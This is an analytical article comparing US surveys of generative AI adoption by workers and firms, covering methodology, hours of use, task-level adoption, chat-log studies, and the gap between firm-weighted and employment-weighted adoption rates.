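The economists now publish their results in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which draws on nine surveys and more than 40,000 respondents. In August 2026, three years and nine months after ChatGPT's release, 60.8% of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, and 40.5% of workers used it for their jobs. The internet took about seven years to reach 60% of people, and the PC had reached 66% after twenty years.

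The tracker also includes the statement that generative AI reached "similar levels of adoption at work (~44%)" in a third of the time that PCs took. The statement is dated August 2026, but the same page gives current work use as 40.5%, about three and a half points lower. The 44% fits the first half of the year, when work use was 43.4% in the first quarter and 45.2% in the second, according to the economists' quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*.

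The one-third ratio holds up fairly well. Generative AI passed 44% roughly three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. By that ratio, computers needed ten or eleven years and would have passed 44% in about 1992. That date has to be an estimate between two measurements, because CPS interviewers asked about computers in 1989 and 1993. The ratio is similar at the August level of 40.5%, which work use of generative AI first reached in late 2025, three years after launch. If computer use rose in a straight line from 25% in 1984 to 44% in 1992, it reached 40.5% after about nine years, again three times as long.

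The fraction depends on the launch dates chosen. Generative AI took less than a quarter as long as PCs if PCs are dated from 1977, and a little over half as long if generative AI is dated from GPT-3 in 2020. "A third" fairly summarizes one reasonable choice of dates, and generative AI has spread through workplaces faster than computers did on any choice in this range. The comparison is also based only on the share of workers who say they use the technology.

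### What other surveys found

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports Pew's latest survey, conducted in February 2026 among 5,119 adults of all ages, mostly online with some interviews by telephone. It found that 49% used chatbots and about a quarter used one daily. Among employed adults, 38% used them for tasks at work. Random recruitment does not remove all bias, because many of the people Pew approaches decline to join its panel or later leave it. The cumulative response rate after these losses was 3%.

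In a February 2026 Gallup poll of 23,717 employees, half used AI in their role at least occasionally, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. Gallup's threshold is low. In its autumn 2025 survey, employees counted as users if they used AI a few times a year, and only about a quarter used it at least a few times a week, according to North State Journal's *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll* (2026).

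Epoch AI, working with the polling company Ipsos, asks about a much shorter period. In March 2026, 50% of adults had used an AI service in the past week (Ipsos, 2026). For the October wave, Epoch AI interviewed 2,015 adults from a panel that Ipsos recruits from random addresses (*Polling on AI usage*, 2026). It changed "past week" to "past 7 days" and warned that such changes could affect the answers. It also hid an invented product in its list of AI services to catch people who were not paying attention, and nobody chose it.

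Two more surveys show how much results can vary. SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) found that 65% of adults had used an AI platform in the past week, while NORC's *AmeriSpeak AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 38% had never used AI in their personal lives, which leaves 62% who had.

| Survey and date | Population | What people were asked about | Time window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPS, August 2026 | Adults 18 to 64 | Using generative AI, for the job or outside it | None | 60.8% |
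| RPS, August 2026 | Workers 18 to 64 | Using generative AI for the job | None | 40.5% |
| Pew, February 2026 | All adults | "Ever" using a chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot | None | 49% |
| Pew, February 2026 | Employed adults | Using chatbots for tasks at work | None | 38% |
| Gallup, February 2026 | Employees | How often they use AI in their role | About a year | 50% |
| Epoch AI and Ipsos, March 2026 | All adults | Using an AI service | Past week | 50% |
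| SSRS, May 2026 | All adults | Using an AI platform | Past week | 65% |
| NORC, November 2025 | All adults | How often they use AI for personal activities | None | 62% |

Age explains most of the difference between the RPS and Pew. The RPS stops at 64, while Pew includes older adults, of whom roughly three-quarters never use chatbots. People aged 65 and over make up about 23% of American adults. If a quarter of them use chatbots, Pew's 49% for everyone implies this for the rest:

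(0.49 − 0.23 × 0.25) / 0.77 = 0.56

The RPS figure for the first quarter of 2026 was 57.9%, according to the economists' series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. Two surveys that recruit people quite differently are therefore within about two points of each other.

Epoch AI and Ipsos found as many users in a single week as Pew found without any time limit, which is plausible because most people who use generative AI use it every week. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts the weekly share at nearly 90% of users. Applying this share to the RPS level for spring 2026 and adding older adults as before gives a weekly figure of about 48% of all adults, close to the 50% in the March poll. Pew's own answers fit this less well, since about three in ten of its chatbot users said they used one less than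 several times a week, though some of them may still use one every week.

Asking about "AI" rather than generative AI raises reported use. NORC's figure for personal use is 62%, well above the RPS figure of 49.7% for use outside work in the same quarter (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*), even though NORC's sample includes older people. Respondents who hear "AI" may think of voice assistants, maps or film recommendations, which the RPS definition excludes. Gallup's question is similarly broad, which, along with its low threshold, can explain why its figure for workers is higher than Pew's.

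Small changes to a survey question about AI use at work can have a large effect on the results. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* cites a Pew report from October 2025 in which roughly one in five workers used AI on the job. Four months later, Pew's figure was 38%. The number of workers using AI is unlikely to have nearly doubled in that time, so much of the increase must come from the difference in questions.

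How respondents were recruited could also matter. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025) reported a late-2025 online survey conducted with Blue Rose Research. Of its 5,660 respondents, 3,382 (60% before weighting) had used an AI service in the past week. A few months later, the figure from Ipsos's randomly recruited panel was 50%, although use was rising in most surveys. Many people in the earlier survey were probably keener on technology than the average American. SSRS's 65% is the hardest figure to explain. It covers the same population and the same length of time as the Ipsos poll, and two months of growth cannot account for the 15-point difference. SSRS's list of named platforms includes Meta AI, which is built into WhatsApp and Instagram, and some respondents may have counted a brief encounter there.

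Surveys taken in 2026 suggest that around half of American adults use generative AI, with a somewhat higher share among those of working age. Estimates of use at work range from roughly 38% to 50%, depending on the definition. Comparing a Pew figure from one year with a Gallup figure from the next could therefore give a misleading trend.

### Free chatbots and expensive computers

Comparing use at work and at home tests Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about the cost of a PC. In 1984, employers paid for office computers, but families had to buy their own, often for thousands of dollars. If price held computers back, generative AI's lead should be small at work and large at home. The working paper found this pattern, and it remains in the revised figures, with a lead of about 7 points at work and more than 30 outside it.

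The objection therefore correctly explains much of the gap, but its implications depend on how the comparison is used. People adopt a technology when they expect it to be worth the money and effort. Suppose a computer costs an employer $3,000 and a quarter of workers have one. Employers must have thought it was worth at least $3,000 for a quarter of their jobs. If a third of workers use a free chatbot, it follows only that a third of them find it worth the trouble of typing a question. Equal adoption rates would then point to a much larger benefit from the computer. Bick and colleagues concede that similar adoption rates at work do not necessarily imply equivalent benefits.

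The comparison measures speed, so it doesn't need a correction for price. Bick and colleagues say low costs may help generative AI spread faster. The internet is a fairer comparison than the PC because many early internet users already had a computer and needed only a modem and a subscription. Generative AI still reached 40% adoption in less than half the time the internet took.

Computers kept gaining users as they became cheaper, but a free chatbot can't get cheaper, so its makers have to attract the remaining people some other way. Gottfried and colleagues asked Pew's non-users for their reasons. Six in ten gave lack of interest as a major one, and 54% were concerned about their personal information. Only 29% said that not knowing how to use a chatbot was a major reason. A lower price would not have removed these obstacles. About two-thirds thought it unlikely that they would use a chatbot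 in the next twelve months, though people are poor at predicting such things and better products could change their minds.

### Use that people do not report

All these figures depend on people knowing that they use AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab warns that self-reports might miss AI built into other tools, such as spell checkers and autocomplete. Pew found that six in ten adults said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results, while 49% used chatbots, so at least 11% of adults read AI-written text without counting as chatbot users. Another 10% were not sure whether they had read such summaries.

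The RPS captures some use of built-in AI. In late 2024, about 16% of respondents reported using generative AI features inside other software, such as Microsoft Copilot. But the survey showed the list of products only to people who had already said they used generative AI. An accountant whose email program suggests replies might answer no when asked about using generative AI and never see the list.

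It is debatable whether such people should count as adopters. A person who glances at a summary above the search results has not decided to adopt anything, and Narayanan and Kapoor would call this deployment. Early computer surveys left out a similar group, since the word "directly" in the 1984 question excluded people who worked from printouts someone else produced.

Respondents may also misreport their AI use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, compares surveys of workers and firms. According to TechInformed, the note lists social desirability as one reason their results differ. An employee might claim to use AI to seem up to date, or deny it because a manager disapproves. This is less of a risk with the 1984 figures, because other people could see a computer on a desk.

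## How much of working time involves generative AI

In 2024, Narayanan criticised the headline figure of 40% because it counts occasional and constant users alike. He pointed to an estimate by Bick and colleagues in the same paper that generative AI assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of all hours worked in the United States. This estimate has since become the main evidence that many people use generative AI but don't use it much.

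### From days and minutes to a share of hours

Hardly anyone records the time they spend with a chatbot, so the RPS relies on workers' memories. Workers who use generative AI for their jobs report on how many days they used it in the previous week and estimate how much time they spent "actively using" it on those days. They choose both answers from a short list. In November 2024, the options for days were one, more than one but not all, and every workday. The options for time were up to 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours.

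Bick and colleagues give the example of someone who worked 40 hours over five days, used generative AI on several of those days, and spent between 15 minutes and an hour on it each time. "Several" could mean two, three or four days. The least this person can have used it is twice for 15 minutes, and the most is four times for an hour:

lower bound = (2 × 0.25 hours) / 40 hours = 1.25%

upper bound = (4 × 1 hour) / 40 hours = 10%

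The upper bound is eight times the lower one. The vague answer about days doubles the range, and the vague answer about minutes quadruples it. The same method gives these results for other answers, assuming eight-hour days:

| Days of use | Time per day | Least possible | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Up to 15 minutes | Almost nothing | 0.6% of hours |
| Several | 15 minutes to an hour | 1.25% | 10% |
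| Every workday | One to four hours | 12.5% | 50% |
| Every workday | More than four hours | 50% | 100% |

The economists then average the lower bounds and the upper bounds across everyone who used generative AI that week. In November 2024, these averages were 6.0% and 24.9% of users' working hours. Users made up 21.7% of all workers, and the rest spent no time on it, so multiplying both averages by 0.217 gives a range of 1.3 to 5.4% for the whole workforce.

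A few heavy users strongly affect the result. About 8% of users said they spent more than four hours a day on generative AI. If they all did so every workday, they would account for 4 of the 6 percentage points in the users' lower bound. Some of them may have counted all the time a chatbot was open on their screen, despite the word "actively". The range accounts only for the width of the answer options, not for people misremembering their week or the chance that the sample was unusual.

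### Three ranges for one year

The first version of the paper, from September 2024, gave 0.5 to 3.5%. The February 2025 version gave 1 to 5%, and by October 2025 Bick and colleagues had changed the range to 1 to 7%, which the version in *Management Science* keeps. All three ranges describe 2024, so the increase from 3.5% to 7% doesn't mean that use at work doubled.

The first change came mostly from better survey questions. In August 2024 the longest option was "more than an hour", so someone who used a chatbot all day could count for as little as one hour. The November options raised that minimum to four hours and separated people who had used generative AI on one day from those who had used it on several. The range went up even though a smaller share of workers had used generative AI in the past week in the November data (21.7%) than in the first version's August data (24.2%).

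The second change followed the correction for question order, which raised the share of workers who had used generative AI in the previous week to 27%. Applying the November range for users to 27% of workers gives 1.6% to 6.7%. The top is close to the new figure, but the bottom is higher than the published 1%, which probably reflects some other adjustment or generous rounding.

Narayanan and Kapoor still cited 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours in their April 2025 essay, two months after the economists had replaced that estimate. The figure was probably too low by about half, but their argument still holds, because the share of adults who use generative AI (45%) is still much larger than the share of working hours that involve it (7%).

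Harvard University's tracker gives a single figure for August 2026, 5.3% of all work hours. A single figure requires an assumption about where people fall within each answer option. When the economists needed one in the February 2025 paper, they used the midpoint between the two bounds. The 5.3% is based on the same kind of answers as the earlier ranges, so if the bounds are as far apart in proportion as they were in November 2024, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2% to 8.5%.

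### About five hours a week

In August 2026, 40.5% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Dividing the hours among them gives each user's average share:

5.3% / 40.5% = 13% of a user's hours

That is about five and a quarter hours in a 40-hour week, but this average includes people who don't use it every week. In late 2024, 14% of those who used generative AI for work had not done so in the previous seven days. If that share is still the same, people who use it in a given week average about six hours.

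An average of 5% of work hours is two hours in a 40-hour week, or 24 minutes per workday. The share varies widely by industry. In November 2024, workers in information services spent 14% of their hours using generative AI, compared with 2.3% in leisure, accommodation and other services.

However, the time per user has barely changed. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who used generative AI for work spent about as many hours a week on it in May 2026 as in November 2024. The published figures are consistent with this. Dividing 4% of work hours, the midpoint of the 1 to 7% range, by the 32% of workers who used generative AI in late 2024 gives 12.5% of a user's hours, close to the 13% for August 2026. Growth in the work-hours share has therefore come almost entirely from new users. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since much better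 models were released in the 18 months to May 2026 and the average user did not spend more time with them.

### The missing hours of the early PC

Whether five hours a week is a lot depends partly on how long people spent using earlier technologies at the same stage. Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that generative AI may have spread more slowly than the PC depends on this comparison, but no good data series exists to test it. CPS interviewers asked whether people used a computer at work but not for how long, and the data on early internet use do not separate work from leisure.

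In 1984, three years after the IBM PC came out, 25% of workers used a computer. For computers to match generative AI's 5.3% share of all work hours, those workers would have had to use one for 21% of the week on average (5.3 / 25), or about eight and a half hours.

Many of them probably spent much longer. Secretaries and other administrative staff were among the earliest users, and a secretary with a word processor could easily type for half the day. If the average user spent 20 hours a week at a computer, computers would have taken up 12.5% of all work hours, more than twice generative AI's current share. The pattern across jobs also fits heavier use by fewer people. Of the twelve occupational groups that Bick and colleagues compare, three had more than half of their workers using computers in 1984, and two had under 10%. In 2024, between 15 and 50% of workers in every group used generative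 AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about hours at work, though the evidence is an inference about secretaries, not a measurement. Comparing computers and chatbots by hours is also a problem because two equally useful technologies can take up very different amounts of time. People sit at a computer while they write, calculate or wait for a phone call, but they tend to consult a chatbot and then stop using it.

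Computers eventually took up far more of the working day than generative AI does now. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), half of employed Americans said their work involved computers a lot, another third said a little, and 17% said not at all. Workers would have to use generative AI for several times as many hours as they do now for it to play as large a part in as many jobs, although they already spend some of their computer time using AI.

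### Daily use and recorded use

People may remember how often they use something better than how many minutes they spend on it. In late 2024, 34% of those who used generative AI for work, or 9% of all workers (10% after the correction), used it every workday. About half of these daily users used it for at least an hour a day, compared with 23% of those who used it on some days of the week.

Daily use seems to have become more common since 2024. In the 2024 RPS, only 23% of people who used generative AI for any purpose had used it every day of the previous week. Pew found in February 2026 that about a quarter of adults used a chatbot daily, which is roughly half of all chatbot users. The surveys' wording explains some of the difference, but the difference is too large for wording to explain all of it. Someone who normally uses a chatbot daily but missed a day that week would count as a daily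 user in Pew's survey but not in the RPS.

Narayanan and Kapoor gave as an example of shallow use that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used "thinking" models on a given day, but this figure was out of date almost as soon as they published it. Days after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, Sam Altman wrote on X that the daily share had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among ChatGPT Plus subscribers. The starting figure for subscribers shows that they had already been using these models considerably more than the 1% suggested. The later figures are harder to interpret because, once the software automatically selects when to use longer reasoning, a rise in the use of thinking models is little evidence of what people are trying to do with them.

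Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* describes a dataset in which 5,000 American members of YouGov's survey panel shared their ChatGPT histories from December 2022 to December 2025. The histories record what people did, so they do not rely on memory. They can show on which days someone used ChatGPT and whether a person who began with one question a week now asks ten a day. Company user counts cannot show this because they do not follow individuals.

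The dataset includes only people who were still using ChatGPT in 2026, which limits what it can show about the early years. It leaves out someone who tried ChatGPT in January 2023, lost interest and never came back. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the first 100 million users concerned these people. The histories will therefore make early users look more persistent than they were. They also leave out use of Gemini or Claude, and people who agree to share their conversations may use ChatGPT differently from those who refuse.

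### "Widespread but shallow"

Hours show how long people use generative AI, but not for which parts of their jobs. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, the RPS economists and Tyler Schumacher asked about individual tasks. They could not ask everyone about thousands of tasks, so they first asked for each worker's occupation. They then looked up its ten most important tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each job. Workers ticked the tasks they performed, 4.7 on average, and then the ones for which they regularly used generative AI. The adoption rate for a task is:

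adoption rate = workers who use generative AI for the task / workers who perform the task

The economists combined four surveys from August 2025 to May 2026, with almost 14,000 employed respondents. More than 80% of occupations had an adoption rate above 20%, but only about one in six had a rate above 70%. Rates for individual tasks were lower. About 40% of tasks had a rate above 20%, and fewer than 3% had a rate above 50%. The highest rate was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information, and the rate was zero for driving trucks and for collecting samples from patients.

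Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow". They use "shallow" to mean that many people who do a task do it without AI. The term doesn't describe how much time people spend using AI. An analyst who uses a chatbot for one research report in ten can count as an adopter for that task, just like one who uses it for every report, so the adoption rates, if anything, make use look deeper than it is.

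Some of the detailed results are also reported to more decimal places than the sample sizes justify. The economists included any occupation with at least 20 respondents. If half of 20 people use generative AI, the standard error is 11 percentage points. Small samples may be why 61% of construction equipment operators and 49% of laundry workers appear as users. The broad pattern does not depend on these occupations, and the ranking of tasks was similar in all four surveys.

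People with the same job title and duties often differ in whether they use generative AI. The task a worker is doing explains only 11% of the variation in whether they use generative AI for it. Adding the worker's identity raises this to 44%, and age, sex, race and education explain little of the increase. These differences between workers are hard to explain by what the models can or cannot do.

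Workers in some jobs also use AI much less than the technology seems to allow. The economists took an existing set of scores for how much language models could speed up each occupation, and calculated the normal level of use for a given score. They would have expected 54% of receptionists and information clerks to use generative AI, but only 7.6% did. Bank tellers, medical secretaries and data entry clerks also used it far less than expected. Confidentiality rules, fixed procedures and a lack of incentive to experiment are plausible reasons, and are the kinds of obstacle Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

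Other results suggest that people may use generative AI for more of their tasks as they gain experience. Among workers in similar jobs, those who had used it for at least six months used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users. Enthusiasts may have started earlier, though, so the economists ran a second test. For each task, they predicted a worker's AI use in their other tasks from how much other people used AI for those tasks. A 10-point increase in use for the other tasks went with a 5 to 7 point increase for the task in question. This result could still be misleading if keen users had chosen jobs full of tasks that suit AI, but it is better evidence than the first comparison that people apply what they learn on one task to others.

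If so, hours per user should be rising, but they are not. Someone who starts in 2026 probably uses generative AI less than someone who started in 2023, so enough beginners could hold the average steady while everyone else's use grows. Experienced users may also get the same result in less time. The average alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations from a real lack of progress.

### Why chat logs give a different picture

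AI companies can study which tasks people use AI for without a survey, because they have the conversations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each used software to sort samples of chats into O*NET tasks. Their results differ sharply from the RPS and from one another. The correlation between any two of the four sources is below 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The table, from Bick and colleagues, shows the percentage of all AI use that went to each of four tasks, by source.

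| Task | RPS | ChatGPT | Claude | Microsoft Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit written materials or documents | 0.1 | 15.1 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Design computer systems or applications | 2.0 | 0.5 | 16.7 | 0.1 |
| Gather information from physical or electronic sources | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 23.2 |
| Direct organisational operations, activities or procedures | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Part of the disagreement is about what each source counts. The number of chats about a task depends on three things:

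chats about a task = how common the task is × share of workers who use AI for it × chats needed each time

Suppose as many people write reports as write software, and 40% of each group use a chatbot for it. If a report takes two chats and a piece of software takes twenty, software will appear ten times as often in the chatbot's logs. The logs also include only people who use the chatbot, so they cannot give an adoption rate.

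The larger problem is that the software usually has no information about the user's job. An economics professor who asks for help with a dataset is, in O*NET's terms, researching a topic in their field, but the software files the chat under "analyse data", which is a task for other occupations. Similarly, lawyers, managers and scientists all edit what they write, but only 2.4% of workers have jobs for which O*NET lists editing as a task. The software therefore files chats from many occupations under the same general tasks. The ten largest tasks make up between 46% and 61% of use in the chat logs, but 22% in the RPS.

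The survey is not necessarily more accurate than the logs. "Editing" describes what people type into a chatbot better than "directing organisational operations" does, and an earlier RPS question that used plain categories also found writing to be the most common use. When the economists grouped the tasks into nine broad categories, the correlation with the RPS rose to 0.58 for ChatGPT and 0.56 for Claude, but only from 0.10 to 0.20 for Copilot. The ChatGPT and Claude samples also left out accounts provided by employers, a serious omission in a study of work.

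The logs are least reliable when researchers use them to estimate which occupations use AI most. If researchers count an accountant's editing as editors' work, editors will appear to use AI more than they do. Several studies of AI's effect on employment have used such estimates.

### Work handed over to AI

Measures of adoption count someone who uses a chatbot to polish a report the same as someone who has it write the whole report. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) surveyed 1,106 employed adults in July 2026 and asked how much of each of ten tasks AI performed. Its usage rates were close to those in the RPS. Of the people who did each task, 57% used AI to design software or computer systems, 46% to analyse data and 25% to maintain records.

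AI seldom did most of the work. Of those who did software design, 10% left most or all of it to AI, and the figure was below 7% for every other task. People reported saving time on 37% of the tasks where AI did a part and on 53% of those where it did most or all. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. Workers used two-thirds of the output with minor or no changes, which could mean that the output was good or that they did not read it carefully.

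One worker in five said that AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. This is stronger evidence that work is changing than opening a chatbot, because it alters who does what. The share of work hours spent using AI doesn't fully capture this change. If a manager stops paying a translator and spends ten minutes a week with a chatbot instead, the measure includes those ten minutes but not the hours of work the translator lost.

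### When nobody is watching the AI work

Even with an ordinary chatbot, hours of use understate how much work AI is involved in. In August 2026 workers' reported time savings came to 2.1% of all hours, in addition to the 5.3% they spent using generative AI. If all the savings came during those hours, work that took 5.3 hours with AI would have taken 7.4 hours without it. Measured by how long the work would otherwise have taken, the share is:

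(5.3 + 2.1) / (100 + 2.1) = 7.2%

The gap becomes much wider with agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. A worker might spend 10 minutes each morning giving an agent instructions and 20 minutes each afternoon checking the result. If each task would have taken the worker four hours, the agent does 20 hours' worth of work a week. The worker actively uses AI for only two and a half hours, or 6% of a 40-hour week, but by the formula above, AI is involved in 35% of the work.

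If a worker used to spend five hours a week exchanging messages with a chatbot and now spends two and a half giving the same tasks to an agent, their use of AI would appear to have halved. Flat hours per user could therefore mean that people have stopped finding new uses, or that they need less time for each one. Counting the agent's own hours would not help much. Someone who runs five agents all day would have 200 hours of AI use in a 40-hour week, and a faster model would record fewer hours for the same work.

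The RPS question about time savings works better for agents, since it asks how much longer the same work would have taken without AI. But it works only for tasks people would have done anyway. If an analyst has an agent read 500 company reports that nobody would otherwise have read, the analyst cannot sensibly say how many hours that saved.

For most workers in 2026, hours are still a useful measure of AI use. Only about 3% of OpenAI's weekly users had taken up its agent products, Codex and ChatGPT Work, by September, and a typical user still spends their AI time writing prompts and reading answers. Hours are no longer a useful measure for the heaviest users. Epoch AI estimates that the value of the work OpenAI's researchers give to coding agents, at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, which the researchers' own working hours cannot have done.

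## What firms report

Workers know how long they use a chatbot, but they may not know whether their employer has changed anything because of it, so researchers also survey firms. These surveys usually cover AI of every kind, not only generative AI, and their results vary widely. In autumn 2026, a quarter of US businesses told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 89% of respondents to a worldwide survey by the consulting firm McKinsey a few months earlier said their organisations used AI regularly. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares both surveys with payments data from the spending platform Ramp, which show that 55.9% of businesses in a sample paid for AI in September 2026.

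### The Census Bureau's two-week question

The lowest figures come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), in which the Census Bureau has asked about AI since September 2023. The Bureau samples about 1.2 million non-farm businesses of all sizes that have employees, and divides them into six panels. It surveys a different panel every two weeks, so each business receives the questionnaire every 12 weeks for a year. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) puts the response rate at around 10%, which meant about 117,000 responses in the winter of 2025–26. With so many responses, chance has little effect on the national figure, but the firms that answer may use AI more or less than those that don't.

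Until November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". This wording left out simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) puts the share of firms that said yes at 3.7% in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then changed the question to cover "any of its business functions", and the first result was 17.3%. Most of that jump came from the wording, since about two in five of the businesses counted as users under the new question would probably have said no to the old one.

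The new question had a much larger effect in some industries than in others. Allen found that reported use rose by 47% in professional services, from about 23% to 33% of firms, and by 159% in manufacturing, from about 5% to 12%. Sector figures have standard errors of 1 to 3 percentage points, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, but a difference this large is unlikely to be noise. The old question covered only AI used to produce goods or services, so a law firm that drafts contracts with a chatbot should have answered yes, but a furniture maker that uses one only to write advertisements should have answered no. The old question was closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by diffusion, and the new one is closer to what people usually mean by "adoption".

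In answer to the new question, 19.8% of businesses said they used AI in the collection that ended on 3 May 2026, and 24.6% did in the two weeks to 4 October. The latest figure, for the two weeks to 1 November, is 25.0%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Bureau changed its wording again on 19 October because of an executive order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", adding that this was formerly called AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, wondered whether the new term would affect the answers. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported that more businesses said they didn't know whether they used it. But the share that said yes barely changed, from 24.6% in the last survey with the old term to 24.2% in the first with the new one.

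A firm that answers yes may still use AI for very little. In a supplement to the BTOS that ran from November 2025 to February 2026, the Bureau asked about 15 business functions. Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), while production and distribution were among the least common. The RPS similarly found that many workers use generative AI for a few of their tasks.

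### Executives with a list of technologies

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher adoption, based on surveys of senior executives. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the surveys put the same questions to executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Central banks ran the surveys in the first three countries, and Macquarie University ran the Australian one. The US answers came from 1,032 executives in the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's monthly Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU).

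The SBU and the British survey recruit people by telephone, check their positions and don't pay them. The economists see this as an advantage, because paid online surveys of executives can attract large numbers of impostors. They also show that ten years of answers about sales and employment follow the official statistics for the whole economy in the US and Britain. This is good evidence that the surveyed firms' growth is typical, but weaker evidence that their use of AI is, since a firm whose finance director volunteers for a monthly survey could have ordinary sales and unusually modern software.

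Executives tick the technologies their firm currently uses from a list of seven, and a single tick makes the firm an AI user. The results for the whole sample were:

| Technology | Firms that use it |
|---|---|
| Text generation with large language models | 41% |
| Data processing with machine learning | about 30% |
| Visual content creation | about 30% |
| Image processing with machine learning | 20% |
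| Robotics | 9% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 3% |
| Any of these, or "other" | 69% |

The share of firms using any AI was 78% in the US, 71% in the UK, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. The 69% figure is too high as a measure of generative AI use, because a factory that uses a robot but no chatbot counts as an adopter. Firms also count as adopters no matter how little they use AI. The UK is the only country with an earlier survey wave, and adoption there had risen to 71% from 61% in early 2025.

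A second wave, between May and July 2026, added Canada, Mexico and South Africa. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, US firms again reported the highest adoption. On balance, only 4% of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some within three years, so adoption by this definition was expected to grow little. In most of the countries, firms expected their use of generative AI to fall. Some may have been disappointed by it, or may expect it to become part of other software and no longer be listed separately.

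### How 18%, 41% and 78% can all be true

Allen compared three American figures from late 2025. The BTOS showed that 18% of firms used AI, the RPS that 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and the SBU that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used AI. Each has a different denominator. A firm-weighted rate counts every firm once, so a bakery counts as much as Walmart. An employment-weighted rate counts each firm by the number of people it employs:

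firm-weighted adoption = firms that use AI / all firms

employment-weighted adoption = workers at firms that use AI / all workers

Take an invented economy of 100 firms, in which most firms are small but most people work for large ones:

| | Firms | Workers per firm | All workers | Firms that use AI | Workers at those firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 95 | 10 | 950 | 13 | 130 |
| Large | 5 | 560 | 2,800 | 5 | 2,800 |
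| Total | 100 | | 3,750 | 18 | 2,930 |

Allen's three figures can all be true at once in this economy. The 18% of firms that use AI employ 78% of workers (2,930 out of 3,750). If slightly more than half of those workers (1,540 people) use AI themselves, 41% of all workers do.

Employment in the real US economy is similarly concentrated in large firms. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but employ 27% of workers, while firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers. Allen concludes that differences in samples and units of analysis are probably the main reason the surveys disagree.

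But the employment-weighted rate is that high only if every large firm uses AI, in both the invented economy and the real one. If all US firms with 50 or more employees used AI, along with enough smaller firms to bring the total to 18%, about 77% of workers would be at adopting firms. In the BTOS, however, only about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI by October 2026, up from around 30% in February. If two of the five large firms in the invented economy used AI, along with 16 small ones, the firm-weighted rate would still be 18%, but the employment-weighted rate would be 34%.

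That is close to what the Census Bureau's own data show. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports a rate of 32% when the responses behind the figure of 18% of firms are weighted by employment. The next table gives both kinds of rate for different questions in the two surveys. For the SBU, the first column counts each firm in the sample equally, although large firms make up a much bigger share of the sample than of firms in the economy.

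| Survey and question | Each firm counts equally | Weighted by employment |
|---|---|---|
| BTOS, AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% | 32% |
| BTOS, workers use AI in their tasks | 23% | 41% |
| SBU, text generation with language models | 46% | 54% |
| SBU, any of seven AI technologies | 69% | 78% |

Weighting by employment raises the BTOS figure from 18% to 32%, still 46 points below the SBU's 78%. Weighting therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the difference between the two surveys. *Firm Data on AI* gives 78% as the share of US firms that use AI, but Allen identifies this as the employment-weighted figure. The unweighted share of firms in the sample is 69%.

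The gap remains among firms of similar size. In the SBU, use of language models was about the same in every size class except the largest. If it was exactly the same in those smaller classes, the two averages in the table imply a rate of about 39% for firms with fewer than 250 employees. In the BTOS, fewer than 20% of the smallest firms and about a third of those with 100 to 249 employees used AI of any kind in spring 2026.

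Weighting cannot explain the rest, a large part of which probably comes from the list of technologies. An executive who sees "visual content creation" on a list may remember the marketing department's image generator, while someone who has to answer yes or no about "AI" may not. In the SBU, 24% of the labour force worked at firms that used some form of AI but not language models. The BTOS also counts only use in the last two weeks. Allen adds that its respondents may think the question is about substantial use, even after the change in wording.

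Survey results also depend on who answers. About 10 to 11% of BTOS respondents said they did not know whether their business used AI. Even if all of those businesses did, the BTOS figure would rise only to about 29% of firms. Senior executives probably know more about their firm's software than whoever answers the Census Bureau, but Allen notes that they may also feel pressure to say they use AI.

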